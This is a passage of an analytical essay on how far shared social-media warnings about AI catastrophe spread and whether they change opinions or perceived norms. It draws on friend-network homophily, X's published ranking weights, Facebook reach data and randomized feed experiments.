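extra concern = (fraction of friends in the more concerned group − 0.5) × gap in concern between the groups

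If 80% of a liberal's friends are liberal and the rest are conservative, the 2026 figures give (0.8 − 0.5) × 17, or about five points. The audience is 58% concerned, compared with 53% in an evenly mixed one. The same calculation for the other divisions, again with 80% of friends in the more concerned group, gives:

| Division, in YouGov's polls | Concern in each group | Concern in an evenly mixed audience | Concern when 80% are in the more concerned group |
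|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative or liberal, 2023 | 45%, 42% | 44% | 44% |
| Liberal or conservative, 2026 | 61%, 44% | 53% | 58% |
| Frequent AI user or non-user, 2023 | 63%, 37% | 50% | 58% |
| Under 30 or at least 65, 2023 | 60%, 30% | 45% | 54% |

The 80% in every row is an assumption, based on the 2015 study, where the median liberal had 20% conservatives among friends who stated a leaning. The table leaves out moderates, middle-aged people and occasional AI users. Even so, strong similarity in politics, age or AI use adds at most nine points. In an audience made up entirely of liberals, 39 in every hundred people would still be unconcerned.

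The inference fails because each of these characteristics is only loosely related to concern about AI. People in a network can have very similar politics and still disagree about AI, just as people who vote alike can disagree about nuclear power.

The calculation would understate agreement if people choose friends who share their views on AI, or have already persuaded their friends. This is most likely in AI safety circles, meaning the researchers, campaigners and online communities who regularly discuss AI catastrophe. How much the calculation understates agreement may also depend on the platform. Bakshy and colleagues note that Facebook friendships mostly come from school, family, social activities and work, while Twitter connections among politically interested users tend to form around shared topics. Someone whose X followers came for posts about AI has an audience selected for its views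 on AI.

Suppose a campaigner has 300 Facebook friends, 30 of them from AI safety circles, and 300 X followers, 240 of them from those circles. If everyone in the circles is already worried about AI risk and half of everyone else is, 135 of the Facebook friends aren't worried, compared with 30 of the X followers. The numbers are invented, but one person's audience could be 55% worried on one platform and 90% worried on another. A sharer can roughly estimate their own share by going through a friend list and counting the people they met through AI safety.

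Some of the 135 don't count as new people under the reach claim, because they will have already heard the warning and dismissed it. But some of the worried friends may count, if they have never heard why researchers think AI could cause extinction.

People can agree with a warning about AI without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely. Almost all of that group (25% of the whole sample) did not rank AI among their two most important issues. A sharer's friends could all say they are worried while hardly any of them treat AI as a reason to vote differently or write to a politician.

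## How far ordinary posts travel on current platforms

Who sees a warning about AI depends on the platform's ranking algorithm as well as the poster's friend list. X has published more of its algorithm than other large platforms have, so it is the easiest place to trace how a post from an ordinary account spreads.

### How X fills a feed

X's default feed, For You, mixes posts from accounts the user follows with recommended posts. According to the notes to X's May 2026 code release (X, 2026), when someone opens the feed, the system gathers recent posts from accounts they follow and searches the rest of X for posts that resemble what they have liked, replied to or shared. It discards duplicates, old posts, posts they have already seen, and posts containing words they have muted.

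For each remaining post, a model estimates the chance that this particular person will like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on. The system multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The highest-scoring posts go into the feed, after a final check for spam, violence and similar problems.

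According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 and shows 35. With 3,000 candidates, the average post has about a 1% chance of being shown. A post gets several chances to reach a follower who opens the app several times a day, but only while the post is recent.

The August release also included the weights. The agency Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, lists them, and these are the ones that matter most to someone sharing a warning:

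| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights apply to predicted chances, not to actions people have already taken, so one copied link doesn't count as much as 40 likes. X gives some actions large weights partly because they are rare.

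If the model predicts a 2% chance that a follower will like a warning, a 0.2% chance that they will reply and a 0.05% chance that they will copy the link, each of these adds 0.01 to the score, for a total of 0.03. A 0.05% chance that the same follower will mark the post "not interested" then subtracts 0.0216, nearly three quarters of the total, which could be enough to keep the post out of that person's feed. Since the predictions draw on past behaviour, friends who dismissed a sharer's earlier warnings will probably see fewer of the later ones.

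A post can get a high score for a viewer who won't welcome it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study that found X's algorithm wrongly counts outrage as interest. Some people may see an alarming post about AI because the model predicts that they will argue with it.

Meta's Transparency Center describes much the same process for the Facebook feed, which gathers posts, predicts reactions and ranks the posts by score. Meta doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Facebook or Instagram.

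### How far to trust the published code

X often changes the numbers in its recommendation algorithm. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version, in which a reply had a weight of 13.5 and about half of some 1,500 candidate posts came from accounts the user followed. The X user Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026 the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, and that of a like from 0.5 to 0.708.

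*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since released weights and visibility rules, but the predictions still come from a model trained on data that outsiders can't see. The code is therefore good evidence of the order of the steps and the direction of each adjustment, but poor evidence of how many people will see a given post.

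In *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that X is testing a tool that shows users any labels on their account or posts that might limit who sees them.

### When strangers see a post

Being unknown limits a post's reach on X less than many users think. In the August code, the system multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author. It also applies stricter visibility rules to strangers' posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that don't apply when the viewer follows the author, so X may show a post to followers while hiding it from everyone else.

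X gives small accounts some help. In August, its system could lift one post per feed to about 15th or 16th place if the post had fewer than 1,000 views and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. A great many small accounts compete for that place. By December, according to Mick, accounts with up to 50,000 followers were eligible, and X tried their posts only on people who read the post's language. Mick suspects that image-only posts may miss out because X can't detect their language. If so, a meme about AI would do better with a sentence of text above it.

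X recommends posts to strangers based on their past behaviour, so a post about AI catastrophe will mostly reach people who already engage with similar posts. This can limit how many new people the post informs, just as homophily does when people share with friends. However, some people who engage with posts about AI are enthusiasts who think the danger is nonsense, and a few may never have read a serious argument for it.

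### Reposting compared with writing a post

On X, original posts have an advantage over reposts. The 0.75 multiplier applies to reposts and replies even when they come from accounts the viewer follows, but not to original posts from those accounts. X now also favours original posts between people who follow each other, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in July in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*. For these posts, the weight of a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20.

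The difference can be large. Take a friend with a 3% chance of liking a warning and a 1% chance of replying to it, where the friend and the sharer follow each other:

original post: 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.215

repost: (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5) × 0.75 ≈ 0.049

The original post scores more than four times as high. The calculation assumes the friend is equally likely to reply to either one, but a good article by a professional may well get more replies than an amateur's summary of it. The bonus also adds little to the score of a post that nobody is likely to answer.

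Reposts are also less likely than original posts to make speaking up look normal, because X removes repeated reposts of the same content and posts the viewer has already seen. If three friends repost the same warning, a fourth may see it only once, which isn't enough for someone who needs several sources before speaking up. If the three each write their own post, the fourth is more likely to see all of them as separate sources.

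Posting repeatedly in a short time is less useful. When several posts by one author are candidates for the same feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44% and the fourth 34%. Later posts keep at least 25%.

Captions that ask people to share may also backfire. Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that, according to X, a labelled post gets no credit for the action it asks for. Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force because one switch is missing from the public code. Facebook reduces the distribution of "engagement bait", which includes posts that ask for shares or comments to get more reach, according to Meta's Content Distribution Guidelines. A campaign that wants supporters to spread a warning is probably better off asking them by email than in the warning itself.

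### Whether platforms demote links

Many users believe that platforms hide posts with links, and marketing advice repeats it. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026), for example, tells musicians about X's "link penalties". Posts by X's executives give the belief some support. Elon Musk, X's owner, wrote in October 2023 that links get less attention because the algorithm tries to maximise time on X, and people who click a link leave. In November 2024 he advised users to put links in a reply and said this stopped "lazy linking", which suggests that X was deliberately demoting links at the time. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, gave a more innocent explanation in October 2025: people who open a link forget to like or reply to the post, so X gets no signal that they valued it.

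The August 2026 weights fit Bier's account better than the idea of a fixed penalty. They give a predicted link click a small positive weight, but the weight of a reply is 25 times as large, so a post that sends readers elsewhere can easily rank below one that draws replies. By December, X had built a rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post attracted far more link clicks than usual, or more than seven reposts for every 100 likes. According to Mick, the rule was switched off. If X turned it on, it could affect articles that campaigners repost more out of duty than enjoyment.

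Facebook's guidelines list kinds of links that it demotes, such as clickbait and pages crowded with adverts, but don't include links to ordinary articles. Even so, 87.1% of views in the US feed in spring 2021 were of posts without a link to another site, according to Meta's first *Widely Viewed Content Report*, and later reports put the figure above 90%. It's unclear from these figures whether Facebook shows links to fewer people or people post fewer of them. Either way, people can get the main point of a warning without clicking if it's in the post itself.

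### What happened to friends' posts

Until about a decade ago, a personal post went mainly to friends, and it reached many of them. *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks* (Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues, 2013) combined a survey with records of 222,000 Facebook users' posts over one month. A typical user's posts together reached 61% of their friends that month. People guessed that a post's audience was 27% of its true size, because they judged by likes and comments, which were poor guides. A post about AI risk that gets no response may still have been seen by dozens of people.

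Facebook has changed since then. In November 2025, US federal judge James Boasberg ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, did not hold an illegal monopoly, partly because its apps had become so similar to TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time viewing content from friends. According to Meta's evidence at the trial, these shares had been 22% and 11% two years earlier.

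Someone who spends half an hour a day on each app therefore gives friends' posts about five minutes on Facebook and two on Instagram. Friends probably account for a larger share of the posts people see than of the time they spend, because a person can take in a friend's meme in two seconds but may watch a stranger's video for a minute. The percentages can also fall while time spent on friends' posts stays the same, if people watch additional recommended videos.

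The change makes the result of a single share more uneven. Suppose a post once reached 100 friends and now reaches 40, but the algorithm also shows one in every 500 such posts to 20,000 strangers. The average reach falls only to 80, because the rare success adds 40 to it, while 499 posts out of 500 reach 40 people instead of 100. These numbers are invented, but any system that replaces friends' posts in the feed with a few popular ones will have this effect.

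Strangers also can't fully replace friends as an audience. They may learn something from the post, which supports the reach claim. But a stranger's worry tells viewers nothing about what their own colleagues or relatives think, so this change weakens the norm claim more than the reach claim.

### Sharing in private messages

In the ruling quoted in *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Boasberg writes that Facebook and Instagram users once shared by posting to a feed for all their friends, but are now more likely to scroll through recommended content and send some of it in private messages.

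A private forward avoids most of the obstacles above. It doesn't have to outscore thousands of other posts, and the recipient knows that a particular person chose it for them. If a sharer sends an article to five friends and three read it, it gets more readers than a public post that 40 friends see and one in 20 reads. Huang and colleagues' finding that closeness makes people more willing to open unfamiliar articles in private messages also supports sending articles privately. A group chat keeps more of a public post's visibility than a message to one person does, because everyone in it can see the warning and how the others respond.

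Private sharing can also help a public post. X gives its largest positive weight to the predicted chance that a viewer will copy the post's link, which people often paste into messages elsewhere. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in January 2025 that how often viewers send a post to others is especially important for reaching people who don't follow its author. A short explanation of AI risk that people want to send to a sceptical brother may therefore reach more of the public than one that only gets likes.

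Since April 2020, WhatsApp has let users forward a message to only one chat at a time once it has been through a chain of at least five forwards. The company reported that the spread of such messages then fell by 70%. Someone who writes a new message with a link avoids this limit and gives the recipient a better reason to open the link.

### Broadcasts and chains

The best records of how large cascades form come from older platforms. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, studied about a billion Twitter posts and reposts of news stories, videos, images and petitions. They reconstructed who had passed each item to whom and measured the shape of each cascade by what they called its structural virality, the average number of steps between any two people in it.

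If one account posts a video and 100 followers repost it directly, the average distance between two people in the cascade is just under two steps, because any two followers are linked through the original account. If the same 101 people pass the video along in a single line, the average distance is 34. Goel and colleagues found every shape between these extremes, but most large cascades were much closer to the first. A cascade's size had little to do with its shape, and was best predicted by the size of its biggest single broadcast. Large cascades were rare, with fewer than one item in a thousand posted by 100 or more people.

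Facebook looked similar several years later, except in how misinformation spread. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook During the U.S. 2020 Election*, reconstructed the cascades of about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Most content spread mainly through Pages, which can show a post to a large audience at once. Misinformation spread more slowly, through long chains of individual users, but still reached millions. A small number of very active people did much of this spreading. The researchers thought Facebook's rules were probably part of the reason, because enforcement concentrated on Pages and groups and left individuals freer to share such posts.

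Private individuals can therefore spread a message to a mass audience by resharing it, without a celebrity or a newspaper, but this is unusual and depends on people who share constantly. This gives little reason to expect that an occasional post will start such a chain. The sample also excludes every post that nobody reshared, so the typical post spread less than the typical cascade in the study.

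Both records come from feeds in which people mostly saw what their contacts had posted or reposted. Recommendation algorithms can now broadcast a post directly to a large audience, so a video can reach a million people with hardly any reposts. Repost counts are therefore a worse measure of spread than they were. Outsiders also have less data to study this change, because X ended free access for researchers in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

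### Sharing without reading

Wide circulation is a poor measure of how many people have read an article, even among those who shared it. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. In about 75% of shares, the person had not clicked the link first. Sharing without clicking was more common for politically extreme articles and for articles that matched the user's own politics.

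Some of these people had probably read the article elsewhere, such as on a newspaper's website, and pasted in the link. Even so, many shares pass on little more than a headline and a picture. People who read only "AI could end humanity" may remember that someone fears this without knowing why.

This matters less for the norm claim, unless viewers suspect that the sharer hasn't read the article either. A sentence summarizing the article's argument would inform people who don't click and show that the sharer had read it.

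### What many small accounts can do together

On this evidence, the typical share reaches a few dozen acquaintances and goes no further. In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015) reached a more hopeful conclusion because they looked at what people with such limited reach achieve together. They studied Twitter messages about three protest movements, including the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Turkey, and sorted participants into layers, from a densely connected core of committed activists to a huge periphery of people who had done little more than repost.

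They then calculated how much of the protest's activity and potential audience would disappear if they removed each layer. Peripheral users did far less per person, but there were so many of them that together they made a contribution to spreading protest messages comparable to the core's. For example, 1,000 activists with 2,000 followers each have two million followers in total, before allowing for overlap, and so do 20,000 occasional reposters with 100 followers each. The reposters are also more likely to have followers whom the activists don't reach.

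The result gives a campaign good reason to recruit many casual sharers, but it gives each sharer weaker reason to expect much, since in this example a reposter supplies a twentieth of what an activist does. Barberá and colleagues also counted followers rather than people who saw a post. In 2013, Twitter showed posts mainly in the order people wrote them, so a follower who was online at the right time had a fair chance of seeing a repost from a minor account. Twitter began ranking its main feed in 2016, and a repost from the same account now has to compete for one of the 35 places.

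The periphery's importance also depends on the subject. When Barberá and colleagues repeated the analysis on Twitter discussions of the Academy Awards and the minimum wage, the periphery was less important than in the protests. In an ordinary week, with no demonstration or deadline to draw in occasional sharers, discussion of AI risk may be more like the minimum wage discussion than the Gezi Park protests. A widely reported resignation or a march could draw in occasional sharers for a few days, and each one's post would then be one of many that their friends see.

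## Experiments that changed what people saw in their feeds

Comparing people who see many warnings about AI with people who see few would exaggerate the warnings' effect, because the first group may have been interested in AI all along. Researchers avoid this problem by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users and later comparing them with users whose feeds stayed the same. The largest experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, and one removed the kind of post that campaign groups ask supporters to make.

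### Three months without reshares

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, removed all posts reshared by friends, groups or Pages from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users who had agreed to take part. The change lasted three months and left friends' original posts in place. The study covered about 23,000 people, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a news release from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs.

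Reshares had made up more than a quarter of the posts in Facebook feeds. Without them, people saw less political news and clicked less, including on partisan news. According to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third. The share from friends fell by ten percentage points, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), and content from groups and Pages took its place.

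Participants whose feeds had no reshares also knew less about recent news. Guess explained in the Princeton release that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so reshares leave people better informed on balance. The loss of knowledge was clear among participants but less certain for Facebook users in general. Only 1.3% of the 14.6 million people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and participants whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user.

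Two studies in which people stopped using Facebook make the finding more credible. In 2020, people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on news knowledge, according to Iyer. That drop would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, found a similar pattern.

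Removing reshares didn't detectably change participants' political opinions, including their polarization on issues, hostility to the other party, trust in the media, belief in the election's legitimacy and support for political violence.

These results support the reach claim, but only for resharing as a whole. Participants in a companion experiment saw an average of 267 posts a day. If a quarter of those were reshares, removing reshares for three months would take about 6,000 posts out of one person's feed, and a single sharer's warning about AI would be just one of them.

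The experiment is weaker evidence about the norm claim. The outcome closest to a perceived norm was how polarized people thought politics was, which didn't detectably change. But participants could still see posts their friends had written themselves, so they kept much of their evidence about what those friends thought.

### Newest posts first, and fewer like-minded ones

Two companion experiments covered the same three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), which Guess also led, participants saw the newest posts first instead of the ones the ranking algorithm had chosen. They spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political content, but their opinions and political knowledge didn't detectably change.

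Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from politically like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower in participants' feeds. This cut the number of these posts that a participant saw from 143 to 92 a day. Posts from neutral sources, rather than politically opposed ones, filled most of the space. Participants reacted to a higher proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

None of the eight measures of political opinion changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. They also tested subgroups that might be easier to influence, such as people with little political knowledge or low digital literacy, and found no significant effect in any of 272 tests.

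### Experiments that did change opinions

Later researchers found effects by changing more specific parts of the feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in Science in 2025 under another title), a browser extension rearranged people's X feeds for a week before the 2024 US election. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and inserted extra ones for others.

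Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The true effects could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the estimates. Piccardi and colleagues took these measurements the day after the experiment ended, so it's unclear how long the changes lasted.

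The second group saw an average of only 11 extra posts a day, or fewer than 80 over the week. These posts shared one theme and had a measurable effect, whereas Guess and colleagues detected no effect from thousands of reshares on every subject. This is encouraging for campaigns that post about a single subject, although hostility towards a familiar opponent may be easier to strengthen than worry about an unfamiliar technology.

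Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ranking algorithms in a longer experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit around the same election. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them, and one added articles from credible news outlets. With all five combined, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. News knowledge didn't change, but only one of the five algorithms was designed to improve it.

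The best evidence that feeds can change opinions on particular issues comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned US users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and paid them to use it. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the study tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

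Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They also gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their party loyalty and feelings about the two parties didn't detectably change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these views, even though that part of the study had three times as many people.

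| Experiment | Users and length | Change to the feed | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, reshares | About 23,000 on Facebook; three months | No reshared posts | None detected |
| *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram; three months | Newest posts first | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook; three months | A third less like-minded content | None detected |
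| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X; one week | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit; up to six months | More constructive posts or credible news | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | 1,206 on X; seven weeks | Algorithmic feed instead of chronological | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
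| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | 3,759 on X; seven weeks | Chronological feed instead of algorithmic | None detected |

### Why switching on and switching off differ

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations. Some users who were new to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. A chronological feed contains posts from every account a user follows, so these users would have kept seeing those activists' posts even if they had switched back.

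The people in the 2020 Facebook experiments had been using its algorithm for years. If the algorithm influenced their opinions, it could have done so long before the experiments began, and turning it off for three months would not have removed the friends, Pages and groups it had led them to. The X study also found no effect when long-term users switched off the algorithm, which is consistent with the Facebook results.

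New follows probably don't fully explain why switching the algorithm on had a different effect from switching it off. Switching it on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%, a smaller change than the one in opinions of Ukraine's president. The posts it showed from accounts people didn't follow probably had some effect too. People also don't unlearn an argument when it disappears from their feed, which could produce the same difference.

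The two groups may also have responded differently because they were different kinds of people. Those who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average. The difference in response remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

The effect on opinions may also depend on whether the content favours one side. Removing reshares on Facebook reduced both like-minded posts (from 53.7% of the feed to 51.1%) and posts from the other side (from 20.7% to 19.7%), so any effects on a person's opinions could have partly cancelled out. X's algorithm mostly favoured one side. The X study is the closer comparison for a campaign about AI risk, which also argues in one direction, but the campaign affects a far smaller part of anyone's feed.

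For someone sharing AI risk content, the main lesson is that experiments that remove content from feeds may underestimate the effect of seeing it for the first time. A share could also have a lasting effect if it leads someone to follow an account. Suppose 200 people see a friend's share of a video about AI risk, and one of them follows the channel and sees four of its posts a week. After a year, that person has seen 208 posts, slightly more than the 200 exposures from the share itself. Because those posts all reached the same person, they do more to keep someone interested than to inform new people.

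### How much the null results rule out

Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, and at that scale an effect too small to detect can still matter. Stray and colleagues found that feelings about the parties changed by roughly 0.03 standard deviations. If reshares about politics shifted opinion on an evenly divided question by that much, and opinions follow a bell curve, about 1.2% of people would change sides, or 2.8 million Facebook users.

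The effect of each sharer would still be tiny. If political posts were as common among reshares as in the median user's feed (6.9%), about 400 of the 6,000 missing reshares were political. The effect of one political reshare is then

minds changed per exposure = 0.012/400 = 0.00003

A political reshare seen by 100 people would change 0.003 minds, or about one mind for every 330 such reshares. The 0.03 figure is an assumption, and reshares may not all contribute equally. But the example shows how resharing could influence millions of people even though an individual sharer usually changes nobody's mind.

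These experiments also changed the feeds of scattered individuals, but not those of most of their friends. If a whole community saw different posts, its members might discuss them, influence each other, and start writing different posts themselves. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone. This objection is more serious for the norm claim than for the reach claim, because a person can learn something from an article nobody else has seen, but worry about AI can't come to seem common unless other people express it.

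Three months may be too short to undo years of Facebook use, as the chronological-feed researchers acknowledged. But length alone doesn't explain the null results, because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after one week, and the effect Stray and colleagues found after several months was no larger. What changed in the feed seems to have mattered more than how long the change lasted, although none of these experiments can measure effects that build up over years.

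The studies may also have missed effects on opinion because of their timing. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that people are especially hard to persuade during a bitterly contested presidential election, when they hear about politics from many other sources. But opinions weren't completely fixed, since about 20% of the comparison group in the 2020 deactivation study reported voting differently from how they had said they would.

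Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta also changed the ordinary Facebook feed during the experiments, introducing 63 emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the affected period. This matters most for the claim that Facebook's algorithm shows people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, because the measures made the algorithm look better than it normally was.

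The emergency measures are less likely to explain the lack of effects on opinion, but they could have influenced the finding about knowledge. If the reshares that remained in the ordinary feed were unusually reliable, participants who stopped seeing them would have missed a larger amount of accurate news than they would at other times. Seeing reshares could therefore be less beneficial in an ordinary month.

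Some critics also worry about Meta's role in the research. The university researchers had the final say over the analysis and the text, but Meta helped shape the research questions. Michael Wagner, a professor the project asked to evaluate its rigour, concluded that the studies were rigorous, although Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar result when they switched off X's algorithm without X's cooperation, which makes it less likely that Meta's involvement produced the null results.

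### Applying the results to AI risk

The finding about knowledge probably applies best to AI risk content. People who don't follow AI news can learn of a researcher's warning from a friend's reshare, just as Facebook users learned of other events in 2020. What they learn depends on the quality of the posts. The 2020 reshares informed people because reliable sources outnumbered unreliable ones, which may not be true of AI memes.

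Opinions about AI catastrophe are probably easier to change than party loyalty. In the X study, views on current issues moved but partisanship didn't, and University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift. Someone who has voted for the same party for 20 years has a habit and a group of allies to defend, while few people have anything similar at stake in their view of superintelligence.

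People have also usually seen less about AI catastrophe than about elections. If people formed opinions by averaging everything they had read on a topic, one more post would make up about 0.25% of the total for someone who had read 400 posts about an election, but 20% for someone who had read four about AI catastrophe. People don't average posts so neatly, but a new argument probably has more influence on someone who has heard few others.

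For the same reason, the resulting opinion is fragile. If the sixth post is a confident rebuttal, it will have almost as much influence as the fifth. A friend who finds a warning convincing on Monday may be reassured by an AI company's video on Thursday, and a survey a month later would find no change. Repeated exposure or following a new account might make the concern last longer, but none of these experiments tested that for AI.

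AI may also be becoming more like ordinary politics, since liberals are now more worried about it than conservatives. If worry about AI becomes part of party identity, people will resist shared posts about it as much as they resist election posts, so a warning may be more persuasive now than in a few years.

The feed experiments are least encouraging for campaign groups that want people to put pressure on politicians. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on political participation. Leaving Facebook for six weeks didn't detectably affect voter turnout, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points. But voting is a habit that campaigns and news coverage already encourage. Hardly anyone writes to a politician about AI, so a friend's post might be the first suggestion that they could.

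## Tests of whether visible sharing changes perceived norms

The feed experiments mostly measured people's own opinions, but the norm claim is about what people think others believe. That claim holds only if people notice a share, take it as a sign of what a group they care about thinks, and then speak or act differently.

Researchers have tested parts of this chain in studies of voting, climate change and same-sex marriage, but apparently never with warnings about AI. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that 80–90% of Americans underestimated how many others were concerned about climate change, which is the kind of error that sharing is meant to correct.

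### How people work out what others think

Tankard and Paluck (2016), in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, describe three sources of information about norms: what individuals do, summary information about a group, and signals from institutions. A friend's post about AI is individual behaviour, a poll or a like count is summary information, and a warning from a government agency is an institutional signal. People notice only some of this information, and their impressions rarely match how those around them behave.

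Prentice and Paluck (2020), in *Engineering social change using social norms*, describe norms as hypotheses that people repeatedly test against what they see. A hotel guest who reads that most guests reuse their towels may check whether a roommate does the same, or how many used towels are on the housekeeping cart. Someone who sees a friend's warning about AI can likewise notice whether anyone brings up the subject at lunch.

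A simple calculation shows how little one share might change, and how silence can cancel it. Suppose someone thinks they know the views of 20 people, two of whom are worried about AI:

perceived share worried = 2/20 = 10%

Suppose a viewer has counted two out of 20 people as worried about AI, or 10%. A friend then posts a warning, which makes it three out of 21, or 14%. But if nine other friends see the post and say nothing, and the viewer counts each of them as unworried, the share falls back to three out of 30, or 10%. People don't keep such exact counts, but a supportive comment under a friend's warning may be worth as much as another post, because the viewer then counts the commenter as worried too.

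Some people influence perceived norms more than others. Prentice and Paluck describe an experiment in which the students who got the most attention from their classmates were recruited to oppose conflict publicly. Other students came to see conflict as less acceptable, and their schools recorded less of it. Higher status doesn't always bring more influence, though. In organisations, people look to those at the bottom of the hierarchy for information about norms, so a junior colleague's post about AI might be better evidence of the office's norms than the director's.

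Prentice and Paluck report that statements about what people in general think influence perceived norms more when they come from acquaintances than from close friends. An old classmate who writes that many people in their profession are worried about AI may therefore change the perceived norm more than a spouse who says the same.

A simple message can have a large effect when people can't observe others' behaviour. Prentice and Paluck give the example of reports that tell households how their energy use compares with their neighbours'. The reports reduce energy use, and the reduction lasts after the reports stop. People can't see their neighbours' electricity meters, so they have nothing to check the reports against. Private worry about AI is also hard to see, which might make both polls and personal posts more influential.

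Whether people know that others have received the same message can also matter. Prentice and Paluck cite research in a Mexican community which found that media changed attitudes and norms by changing what people believed about each other, rather than by persuading them one at a time. This is another reason to prefer a public post or a group chat over separate private messages for changing a norm.

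### Friends' faces and voting

The largest test of whether people follow their friends' visible behaviour took place on Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly divided adult US users who visited the site that day into three groups.

About 60 million Facebook users saw a message encouraging them to vote at the top of their feed. It had a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of all users who had clicked it, and profile pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 people saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond and colleagues then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

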